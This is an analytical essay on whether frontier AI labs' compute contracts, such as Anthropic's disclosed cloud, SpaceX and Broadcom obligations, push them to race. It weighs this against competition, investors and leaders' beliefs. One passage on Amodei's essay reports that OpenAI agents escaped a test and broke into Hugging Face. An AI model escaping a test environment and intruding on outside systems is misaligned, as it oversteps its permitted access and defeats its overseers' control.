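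Race models differ on how competitors respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match the slowdown. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop permanently. When the risk is high compared with the profits from continuing, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a long delay, both may keep going until disaster occurs. A firm that thinks its rival would never stop may also keep going. Beliefs about competitors can therefore matter as much as beliefs about the technology.

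Labs could change pace even if their beliefs and contracts stayed the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms pause while their technology is only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is far ahead.

### When the hurry comes before the contracts

Rapid launches can cause compute commitments, because a lab that launches often and sells well needs more computing to serve its customers and signs contracts to get it.

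Anthropic's growth in early 2026 fits this. Amodei told the company's developer conference that it had planned to grow about tenfold that year and was now growing at a pace that could make it 80 times bigger, according to the Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026). A month earlier, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. Limits and outages are better evidence of a shortage than a company's own description of its demand, since no company wants them. Amodei also said on the podcast that a lab that used all its computing for training would have no revenue, and without revenue it couldn't raise money or sign the next compute deal.

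OpenAI's case is less clear. In November 2025 Altman said that shortages of compute were already forcing the company to limit its products and delay new features, and that having too little was a bigger risk than building too much (Malay Mail, 2025). An OpenAI spokesman made a similar point about demand to the Wall Street Journal. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was also spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity for demand it could not foresee, and that part of its spending can't be a response to customers it already had.

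Checking whether the contract or the launch came first does not settle which caused the other. Labs order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes expected future demand as the key variable in these decisions. A lab may therefore sign a contract today to serve customers it hopes to win with a model it plans to release next year. The contract then comes before the launch, as the critics expect, even though the planned launch is the reason for the contract.

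Moving quickly can also lead a lab to make compute commitments that later push it to move quickly again. A lab might launch a model quickly, sign compute contracts to serve its new customers and then, when growth slows, launch the next model early to pay for them. A study that began after the contracts were signed would find only that the bills hastened the next launch, and one that ended before growth slowed would find only that customer demand led to the contracts.

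### Announcements meant for investors

Labs may make some large commitments partly to impress investors. Bebchuk and Stole (1993) show how this could happen when managers care about their company's near-term share price. If investors can see how much a company puts into long-term projects but not how productive those projects are, they take high investment as a good sign, because companies with good prospects have reason to invest more. Managers then invest too much to give that impression. If investors cannot see the amount, managers invest too little, because the spending only makes current results look worse.

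Investors can easily see a $100 billion computing deal but will find its return very hard to judge. They can also see frequent launches, so a lab that is raising money has reason to announce large deals and launch often. The size of the announced deal may matter more to fundraising than the size of the obligation. Nvidia's $100 billion pact with OpenAI, for example, later shrank to $30 billion. In November 2025, Nvidia was still cautioning that a final agreement was not assured, according to Newsio (2025).

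The Chinese company data contain some evidence of this signalling. Among companies that found it hard to raise money, those that talked more about AI invested less in it three quarters later. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* interprets the talk as a cheap substitute for investment. The finding applies only loosely to frontier labs, which spend heavily on AI, but it suggests that outsiders should trust a company's announcements least when it most needs money.

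Announcements can also be aimed at rivals. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) found that North American paper companies were more likely to abandon capacity projects they had announced if rivals then announced unexpected projects. A company that understands this has a reason to announce a lot of capacity early, some of which will never be built.

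If signalling explains the pattern, labs' haste should track headline figures and funding rounds more closely than binding obligations. The headline figure should also fall quickly when investors stop liking it. Futurism reported that OpenAI lowered its figure as investors grew uneasy about companies trying to outdo each other's spending plans, but that unease could just as well have made OpenAI worry about paying for its commitments.

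### Leaders who persuade themselves

Signing a large contract may also strengthen a leader's belief that the demand will come. Arkes and Blumer found a similar effect in questionnaires about sunk costs, where people who had already put money into an imaginary project rated its chance of success higher than people who had not. But a board's decision to approve a real data centre is very different, and leaders of AI labs get far more information about their projects than the people in those studies did.

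The invented lab-quarters could also come from a world in which signing changes beliefs. Suppose all the labs start out alike, and signing raises leaders' expectations, so that leaders have high expectations in 40 of the 50 lab-quarters with large contracts but only 10 of the 50 without. As before, high-belief leaders are fast 80% of the time and low-belief leaders 20%. These assumptions produce the same table, but now the contracts raise the share of fast lab-quarters from 32% to 68% by changing what leaders believe. An observer who compared only leaders with the same beliefs would miss this effect.

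The numbers alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Evidence of what leaders expected before they signed would help, because a leader who had already held the same view for years did not get it from the contract.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows what should happen if each explanation were the main one. The first two columns of predictions assume that only one thing changes at a time, which is rare in practice.

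| Main explanation | Commitments fall, beliefs stay the same | Beliefs change, contracts stay the same | A lab slows down under heavy commitments | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills push labs to hurry | The lab becomes more patient if the cut is large enough | Little change, unless investors or customers also change their minds | Rare, unless investors fund the delay or existing customers can pay for it | Labs with large binding bills relative to their money hurry most, even when leaders' beliefs are similar |
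| Leaders' beliefs cause both | The lab is as keen to hurry, though it has fewer chips | Pace changes soon | Happens when leaders come to see more danger or less urgency, whatever the bill | Leaders who expect AI soon hurry even at companies that owe little |
| Competition causes both | No change unless rivals also cut | Little change while the prize still looks large and rivals keep going | Happens mainly when the lab expects rivals to slow too | Close rivals move at similar speeds despite different bills |
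| Growth creates the need for capacity | Fewer chips may delay launches, but caution stays the same | Little change while customers keep coming | New contracts shrink later, as growth slows | Contracts follow growth in customers |
| Announcements are meant to impress investors | No change if only the headline figure falls | Pace follows investors' mood more than leaders' beliefs | Least likely just before the lab raises money | Haste follows headline figures more than binding obligations |
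| Contracts change leaders' beliefs | The lab becomes more patient slowly, as its leaders' confidence fades | Pace changes soon | Happens after leaders lose confidence | Leaders become more confident after signing |

Many observations fit both the claim that compute commitments make labs act aggressively and the claim that leaders' beliefs cause both the commitments and the aggression. The most obvious is that a lab with huge contracts launches quickly. Another is that a lab cuts its commitments and slows down after disappointing sales, since the poor sales would have lowered its leaders' expectations as well as its bill.

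A lab that cuts its commitments and keeps hurrying may still be hurrying because of them. In the bankruptcy example, the owners' choice changed at a bill of 50, so a lab that cut its bill from 80 to 60 would still launch early, just as it would if its leaders' beliefs were the only cause. If a lab cut only a headline figure and still owed the same amount, its continued hurry would be even weaker evidence that commitments don't matter.

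A short delay at a heavily committed lab could also have more than one cause. Its leaders may have become more worried about safety, or customers may have been waiting for capacity, so the lab could sell the computing it freed and pay its bills as easily as before. When a chief executive says the company must grow revenue quickly, it might need the money for contracts it signed last year or for new ones, which a leader who expects powerful AI soon will want to sign whatever the company has already committed to.

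## What the contracts oblige labs to pay, and the ways out

In the bankruptcy example, a lab that owed 80 became patient again once it shed a little more than 30 of that. A real lab may also owe much less than its headline figure. Anthropic has disclosed more of its contracts than OpenAI has, because it had to describe its obligations before it went public in November 2026.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

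Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations that month, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year over the following 15 years.

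Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's compute bill. Revenue was still growing, but by less than in the previous quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's filings, projects revenue for the next four quarters at $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it keeps the third quarter's pace. The compute bill would equal 87% of revenue in the first case and 37% in the second.

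Anthropic could pay the first year's bill in either case. It had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which raised roughly $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that seven of Anthropic's suppliers also agreed to buy $26.0 billion of stock at the offering price. Together these come to around $235 billion, more than three times the first year's bill but only about half of what falls due before the end of 2030. Anthropic must earn or raise the other half, as well as the money for salaries and its other expenses. Bankruptcy within a year therefore looks very unlikely, but the payments due from 2028 to 2030 could put the company under pressure.

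Bills that don't change with demand have helped Anthropic so far. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved. In a slump, the same bills would take up a larger share of revenue. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If revenue had been 30% lower and Anthropic could not have cut any of that cost, the figure would have been 83 cents.

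### What it must pay even for idle machines

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean. The Google commitment runs until July 2033 and the Amazon one until April 2036, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft, describing similar terms with Amazon. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract early only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

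The draft also covered about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. Together with the three cloud minimums, the leases come to $437 billion, nearly half of the November total.

### Why the press reported smaller totals

Newspapers gave several other totals in the weeks before the share sale, because they worked from different drafts and counted different things.

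| Total | Where it came from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, September 2026 | Expected spending with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's AI business and the chip maker AMD |
| $475 billion | Public filing, October 2026 | Purchases of cloud computing, including from SpaceX and two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, but no chip leases |
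| $750 billion | Later draft, October 2026 | About $450 billion of cloud computing, more than $160 billion of chip leases and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation |
| $900.9 billion | Amended filing, November 2026 | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, including leases that have not started |

Anthropic said that about 80% of its $518 billion in commitments was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom in that draft add up to almost exactly 80%, so the other 20% probably consists of its commitments to SpaceX and AMD.

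Kahn describes the $750 billion as the cloud purchases plus the chip leases, but those come to only about $636 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the difference to deals that Anthropic had not yet signed. Up to $150 billion of the total was therefore not a debt, because the company could still refuse those deals.

The $900.9 billion does not include agreements with no fixed amount. Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under these agreements, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Those payments depend on how much capacity the suppliers make available, when they deliver it and on what terms, so Anthropic is not yet obliged to make them.

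### Leaving on notice: the SpaceX contract

Some of the total is easy to escape. Under the terms that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice. (SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months.)

The two companies have since made the deal larger and harder to leave. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic had agreed by October to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. From 30 September 2026 until then, it owes at most about $25 billion, or about a fifth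 of the $120.5 billion. Once both initial periods are over, it will be committed to only 90 days of payments at any time, or about $9 billion.

Leaving would also have costs outside the contract. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or two to four months of payments at the old rate. The estimate covers duplicate capacity during the move, rebuilding Anthropic's systems to run elsewhere, and slower service. If the cost has grown in proportion to the contract, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion, far less than the $75 billion or more that Anthropic would save by leaving in mid-2027.

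Leaving might cost even less in a slump, because a lab with idle machines does not need to replace them. In a boom, leaving costs much more than Rolfes's estimate, because Anthropic would lose the customers that the machines were serving. Leaving is therefore cheapest in a slump, when the payments are hardest to make and critics expect them to make a lab reckless.

SpaceX has the same right to leave, and Elon Musk, who runs it, wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, that the shortage meant it could easily find other customers for the capacity. It had a motive to say so, because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic and that it need not publish the contract. But if SpaceX is right, Anthropic could lose a large supplier at three months' notice while its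 own customers are waiting.

That risk gives Anthropic a reason to sign long contracts elsewhere. The company told investors it intends to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives. *Anthropic, Amended* points out that notice on the SpaceX agreements becomes possible about nine months before most of Anthropic's conditional long-term commitments start to cost money. A contract that is easy to leave puts little pressure on Anthropic's finances, but it can lead the company to sign others that are much harder to leave.

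### Options and announcements that shrink

A lab can also reserve the chance to buy capacity without promising to buy all of it, as Anthropic does when it leases buildings before it commits to chips. The optional part can be large. OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, may eventually reach 8 gigawatts, but only the first 800 megawatts have an expected date, 2028. Nvidia estimates total spending of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which would put the whole site at $400 billion to $480 billion and the first 800 megawatts at about a tenth of that. The remaining capacity needs power plants and transmission lines that nobody has built yet.

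A reported deal can also shrink before anyone signs it, as the financing for the same campus did. In July 2026 reporters learned that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion. By 14 August the figure was less than $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed a deal that capped the guarantee at $105 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

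Both numbers refer to Nvidia's guarantee, not to what OpenAI owes. OpenAI will rent the campus for up to 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia has promised to support some of the lease and power payments, and the value of parts of the site, if OpenAI defaults. That promise helps SB Energy borrow. With a smaller guarantee, SB Energy and its lenders carry more of the risk, but OpenAI's rent could stay the same. It would have been a mistake in July to add $250 billion to OpenAI's commitments, because Nvidia never signed for that amount and the promise was Nvidia's, not OpenAI's.

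Nvidia's investment in OpenAI also shrank between the announcement and the deal, but this made OpenAI's bills harder to pay, because it got less money than the announcement suggested. A cut to an announced sum can therefore reduce or increase the pressure on a lab, depending on whether the lab was going to pay the money or receive it.

### Why a supplier might agree to less

A lab that has signed a firm contract can still ask the supplier to change it. Suppose a supplier is due 80 and the lab can pay only 60. If other customers would pay nearly 80 for the same machines, the supplier has no reason to accept 60. In a slump, other customers might pay only 40, so the supplier does better by taking the 60. It also avoids having to tell its shareholders that a large customer has failed.

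Suppliers of the leading labs have a lot to lose in that situation. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had $625 billion of unfilled cloud orders early in 2026 and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of them, or about $281 billion. That share worried some investors. Oracle, another big supplier to OpenAI, would have a similar reason to prefer a smaller contract to a broken one.

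Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their terms repeatedly. In late 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's cloud business first, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI could sell all its services through any cloud provider and that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have a cap. The SpaceX amendments increased Anthropic's spending as well, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in November. So far, renegotiation has mostly led to larger commitments, as one would expect while demand is strong. This gives little idea of what would happen if a lab asked for relief.

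Amazon has an additional reason to be flexible with Anthropic. It holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. That is more than the $110.0 billion Anthropic must spend with it over ten years, and much of that spending would go on Amazon's own costs. Amazon would lose far more from Anthropic's bankruptcy than from a few postponed payments. (The shares would also be worth less if Anthropic were in trouble, which would weaken the motive somewhat.)

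A supplier can also postpone a payment without reducing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that notes worth $42 billion cover Anthropic's chip rent, and that the 9% interest on them compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic used the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. This protects a lab that is short of cash for a few months, but makes things worse for one that already owes too much.

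Google's terms could add more direct pressure. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which would give Anthropic a reason to launch sooner even if it could easily pay its existing bills. Of the terms in these contracts, this is the closest to the earlier example's payment for launching by a given date, though a lab can also meet a revenue target by selling more of an old model or buying more capacity to serve customers.

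Other arrangements would be harder to renegotiate. To change the lease on its Google chips, Anthropic would have to persuade Broadcom and perhaps many lenders, rather than one supplier that also owns its shares. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a lab asking for relief is in real trouble or only bargaining, so a renegotiation can fail even when it would benefit both sides.

### When the supplier is late

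Anthropic pays later when a supplier is late, and it can leave some contracts altogether if the supplier fails to meet a condition. Lambda missed a deadline for a building lease, so Anthropic may end a contract worth $34.9 billion, according to the industry analyst Patience. Up to $44.6 billion in commitments to Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found.

More such failures are likely. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of the planned pipeline is credible. Some former bitcoin miners building for Anthropic have renegotiated their leases and pushed back delivery dates. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that earn money only from AI data centres. He competes with them to sell computing capacity,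 but Patience reports that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, yield around 15%, which suggests that investors see a serious risk of default.

Delay can also hurt a lab. Anthropic's customers still want the capacity, and the company told investors that the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A delay helps a lab that has ordered too much compute, but Anthropic has ordered too little, so a supplier's failure could make its finances worse even as its headline figure falls.

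### Reselling the capacity

The price of short-term compute also suggests that a lab with spare capacity could sell it easily today. If newcomers pay more than Anthropic does under its multi-year contracts, Anthropic could sublet some of its capacity without a loss, perhaps even at a profit, provided its contracts allow it. Few labs would want to, because their own customers are waiting for compute. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

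In a downturn, a lab would need to resell capacity while many others were also trying to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the contract value in AIStockWire's figures, so if businesses cut their spending on AI and left Anthropic with too many machines, OpenAI, the only comparable buyer, would probably have too many as well.

How much a right to resell helps depends on the resale price. The invented lab with a bill of 80 became patient again if it could resell half its capacity at no loss. If it gets only 50 cents on the dollar for that half, its bill falls to 60 and its owners still prefer to launch at once. It needs at least 75 cents to get the bill down to 50. A right to resell therefore protects a lab from its own mistakes, such as ordering more than its customers want, but not from an industry-wide slump, when resale prices would fall.

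Bargaining and resale partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppliers are least willing to cut prices during a shortage, when a lab can resell its idle machines, and most willing during a slump, when the lab can't. But a lab can resell as soon as it finds a buyer, while a price cut needs the supplier's agreement, so a board deciding whether to delay a launch would have to guess how generous its suppliers would be.

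### How much of the total is hard

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion total came from agreements that it or a supplier could already end, or that would start only after some condition was met, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. If that amount was unchanged eight days later, when the total was $900.9 billion, roughly $687 billion came from other agreements.

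The SpaceX contract creates some doubt about that result. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due within a year, but SpaceX's charges from June to September 2027 alone would come to about $12 billion. So the $213.8 billion can't include all the avoidable SpaceX payments, probably because Anthropic couldn't yet give notice. Either the missing payments are in the remaining $687 billion, in which case about $90 billion more is avoidable, or Anthropic left them out of its total.

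| What counts as hard | Amount | Share of the headline total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Anthropic reported | $901 billion | 100% |
| Without agreements that are conditional or that a party can already end | $687 billion | 76% |
| Also without SpaceX payments after the earliest exit, if the total includes them | about $600 billion | 66% |
| Only the three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases | $437 billion | 49% |

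A reasonable estimate of the hard commitments is $600 billion to $690 billion, or two-thirds to three-quarters of the headline total. The $437 billion in the last row is too low, since Anthropic has other leases and power contracts that it probably can't cancel either. The estimate assumes that suppliers deliver everything else on time and that nobody renegotiates, so Anthropic could end up paying less.

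The payments due soonest are the hardest. Only about 6% of the first year's bill was conditional or terminable in the November amendment, compared with about a quarter of everything due later. A lab can therefore do little about next year's bill by cancelling contracts, but it has some room to cut the bills for 2028 and afterwards if it decides early enough. (Large customers do sometimes give up capacity in this way: Microsoft cancelled data-centre leases in 2025, and OpenAI dropped planned sites in 2026.)

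Anthropic has much more money than it is unavoidably committed to pay in the next year, which weakens the simplest version of the claim that compute commitments cause aggressive conduct. But its hard obligations total about $600 billion, roughly nine times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company could not pay that out of its present business, so it has a financial reason to keep growing, as it has told investors. Whether it must launch less carefully to grow enough depends on how fast its revenue would grow otherwise.

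### What the companies have not disclosed

Outsiders know more about the total value of these contracts than about their terms. Companies often black out prices and other sensitive details in the contracts they file, and they don't have to file some contracts at all. SpaceX, for example, left its Anthropic agreements out of its June prospectus exhibits and has not named Anthropic in its filings since. Its third-quarter report mentions a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of its revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic.

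*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with 2026 filings by its suppliers, investors and landlords. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships. Anthropic did not name the network company Akamai, which reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic. Adding up the commitments to suppliers named in the prospectus would therefore leave out some of what Anthropic has committed to pay, though the overall total may include it.

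Even for the SpaceX deal, which outsiders know unusually well, Anthropic's October filing did not give the exact end date or the fees for the months before full delivery. Anthropic could reach the $120.5 billion between July and December 2029, depending on those fees. If the agreements still end in May 2029, $6 billion to $19 billion would go unspent.

The undisclosed terms could raise or lower the estimate. If the leases forbid subletting, Anthropic would have to bargain with its landlords before it could resell any capacity. If they let it postpone rent, or reset the price when the market falls, it would owe less in a slump than the published totals. Such clauses would matter most when revenue falls short, so a company that has them might be under much less pressure to launch than a rival with the same published total.

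## What filings, executives and staff say about the pressure

A contract's terms limit how much pressure it can put on a lab, but they don't show whether the lab's leaders hurry because of it. Some leaders have explained in public why labs hurry, and they rarely mention compute bills. They talk about rival companies, investors, China and the good that the technology could do, and one speaker often gives several of these reasons.

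### The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus

The clearest statement about pressure from bills is in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Kahn reported that the company told investors it must win more customers and "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments.

Lawyers make this part of a prospectus as inclusive as they can, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk that the company left out. Anthropic's list also covers human extinction, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A week after the first filing, the company added a warning that AI may "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy, Rijo reports. The sentence about growth therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the commitments could matter to a shareholder,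 but not that its managers launch models early because of them. The sentence is still probably true, because regulators can punish a company for misleading investors.

Anthropic may also be able to pay for its compute commitments while growing much more slowly than it has been. If compute still cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, the company would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to cover the roughly $117 billion a year due from late 2027 until the end of 2030. That is three times the third quarter's rate, and revenue in that quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic told investors to expect slower growth.

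Even slower growth depends on models that customers prefer. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter partly to recent Claude models that people disliked, at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, a lab has to keep up with its rivals to pay large bills, and its leaders could honestly call that pressure competition.

### Investors and commercial incentives

In a 2025 interview, Amodei said that he did not favour pausing AI and thought a pause impossible anyway. He first cited "geopolitical adversaries" who would carry on regardless, then said that he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". Even OpenAI's headline figure for compute commitments that year was only $1.4 trillion, so he probably meant investors across the whole industry, including shareholders in companies that sell chips and computing. Such investors want growth from a lab whether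 or not it has signed any compute contracts.

Amodei returned to the subject in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. Those incentives could include the need to pay a supplier, but they also include the ordinary wish to win customers, which a lab with no debts would share.

His proposed remedy is a better guide to what he meant. He wants labs to slow down together, first within democratic countries and then worldwide, and argues that this would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A coordinated slowdown would let every lab keep its place in the race, but the compute bills would still fall due. Someone who thought the bills were the main obstacle would be more likely to ask for longer payment terms or new funding. (Coordination would help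 a little with the bills too, since customers could not leave for a rival's newer model.)

In the same essay, Amodei also gives belief in the technology as a motive. He writes that he has worked on AI for twelve years because he thinks it could greatly improve human life, and that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. "I feel the urgency personally," he adds. He had this motive before Anthropic existed, so the company's contracts cannot have created it.

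Yet Amodei uses the essay to argue for going slower, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A leader who expects powerful AI soon can therefore want both to hurry because of the benefits and to slow down because of the dangers. If leaders' beliefs cause labs to hurry, their beliefs about what rivals will do or how dangerous the technology is may matter more than their beliefs about when it will arrive.

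### Rivals and China

Anthropic's executives most often blame rivals for the pressure. In February 2026 the company removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. This concern about rivals was not new, though a sceptic could suspect that money also played a part, since Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors that month. Since October 2024, before its largest bills, the policy had let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones passed a danger threshold. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else, in a passage quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

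OpenAI's leaders have made similar statements. In late July, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point advance so fast that "the world will need to pace" it, and offered to help governments and other labs develop the means, but did not mention what it owes. In November 2025, Altman complained of having too little compute.

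Other people point to China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury response to talk of a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei warns in his essay that authoritarian powers may control the technology if companies like his don't build it.

Executives have reasons to blame rivals rather than compute bills. A chief executive who blames rivals can ask the government to restrain every company, so their own would lose little ground. One who admitted to cutting tests short to pay a supplier would alarm lenders and customers, and would have to explain why the company signed the contract. Executives' silence about bills is therefore weak evidence that the bills don't matter. Their complaints about rivals deserve more weight when less senior staff say the same, since most staff don't have to reassure lenders.

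### What lab employees wrote in July

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They did not mention compute contracts, debts or investors. About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which includes the full text.

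The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that evening, along with the 70 public comments some of them had left. None mentions compute contracts. About 18 mention a race or competition between companies or countries. Grace Atwood of Anthropic is the only one to mention "commercial pressures", which she says keep growing while safety gets only brief attention. Toby Scales of Google Cloud wrote that the "demands of capital markets" must not be the only thing that shapes AI. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could probably coordinate, and worried more about an arms race with China.

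A few employees link the pressure to the conduct critics complain about. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace of AI put "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was making all the labs do as little as they could about catastrophic risks.

Seven of the about 18 people who mention a race work at Google or Meta. Both companies have large advertising businesses that can help pay for their computing, so neither depends on its next AI model to stay solvent. If compute bills were the main reason for haste, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI should feel much more pressure to hurry than staff at Google and Meta. The comments show no such difference, although a sample of 70 volunteers is too small to measure one.

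The comments have other limits as evidence. The signers had just read a letter that blamed competitive pressure, and some probably borrowed its words. They were also explaining why the world might need to slow down, not why their own employer hurries. Most are researchers and engineers, who would notice a shortened test but might never learn that a payment to Google was due.

"Competitive pressure" can also mean different things to different readers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says people in the industry take it to mean a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. Outsiders, it adds, will take it to mean that labs don't want to stop making money while everyone else carries on. Many of the letter's critics replied that the signers could simply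 stop. A lab with no large bills could stop more easily than one with $70 billion due within a year, but no one who commented on the letter gave that as a reason.

### Staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had signed the July letter. In a series of posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, describes his concerns as unsafe practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

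That remark links pressure directly to less caution, and Coxon had seen two of the leading labs from the inside. He also gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave, so he had no financial reason to protect the company. But he was describing pressure to race, and a researcher who trains models is poorly placed to know whether the company's finances add to it. People who resign in protest are also among the unhappiest employees, so their accounts may be more negative than average.

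Some colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon, which makes it less likely that he was merely disgruntled. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Both agreed that the danger is serious, but neither remark explains why labs press ahead despite it.

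David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. A broken culture could come from debts, rivals, investors or ambition, so his complaint isn't evidence for any one explanation over the others.

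### Karpf's objection

Amodei wrote his essay a few weeks before Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO). The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about commercial incentives but thinks he can't see how they apply to himself. Karpf writes that Amodei is very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He expects Anthropic to behave like any other big business. He compares the outside evaluators Amodei has promised to let in with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, because neither could impose a penalty. Karpf wants governments to make AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

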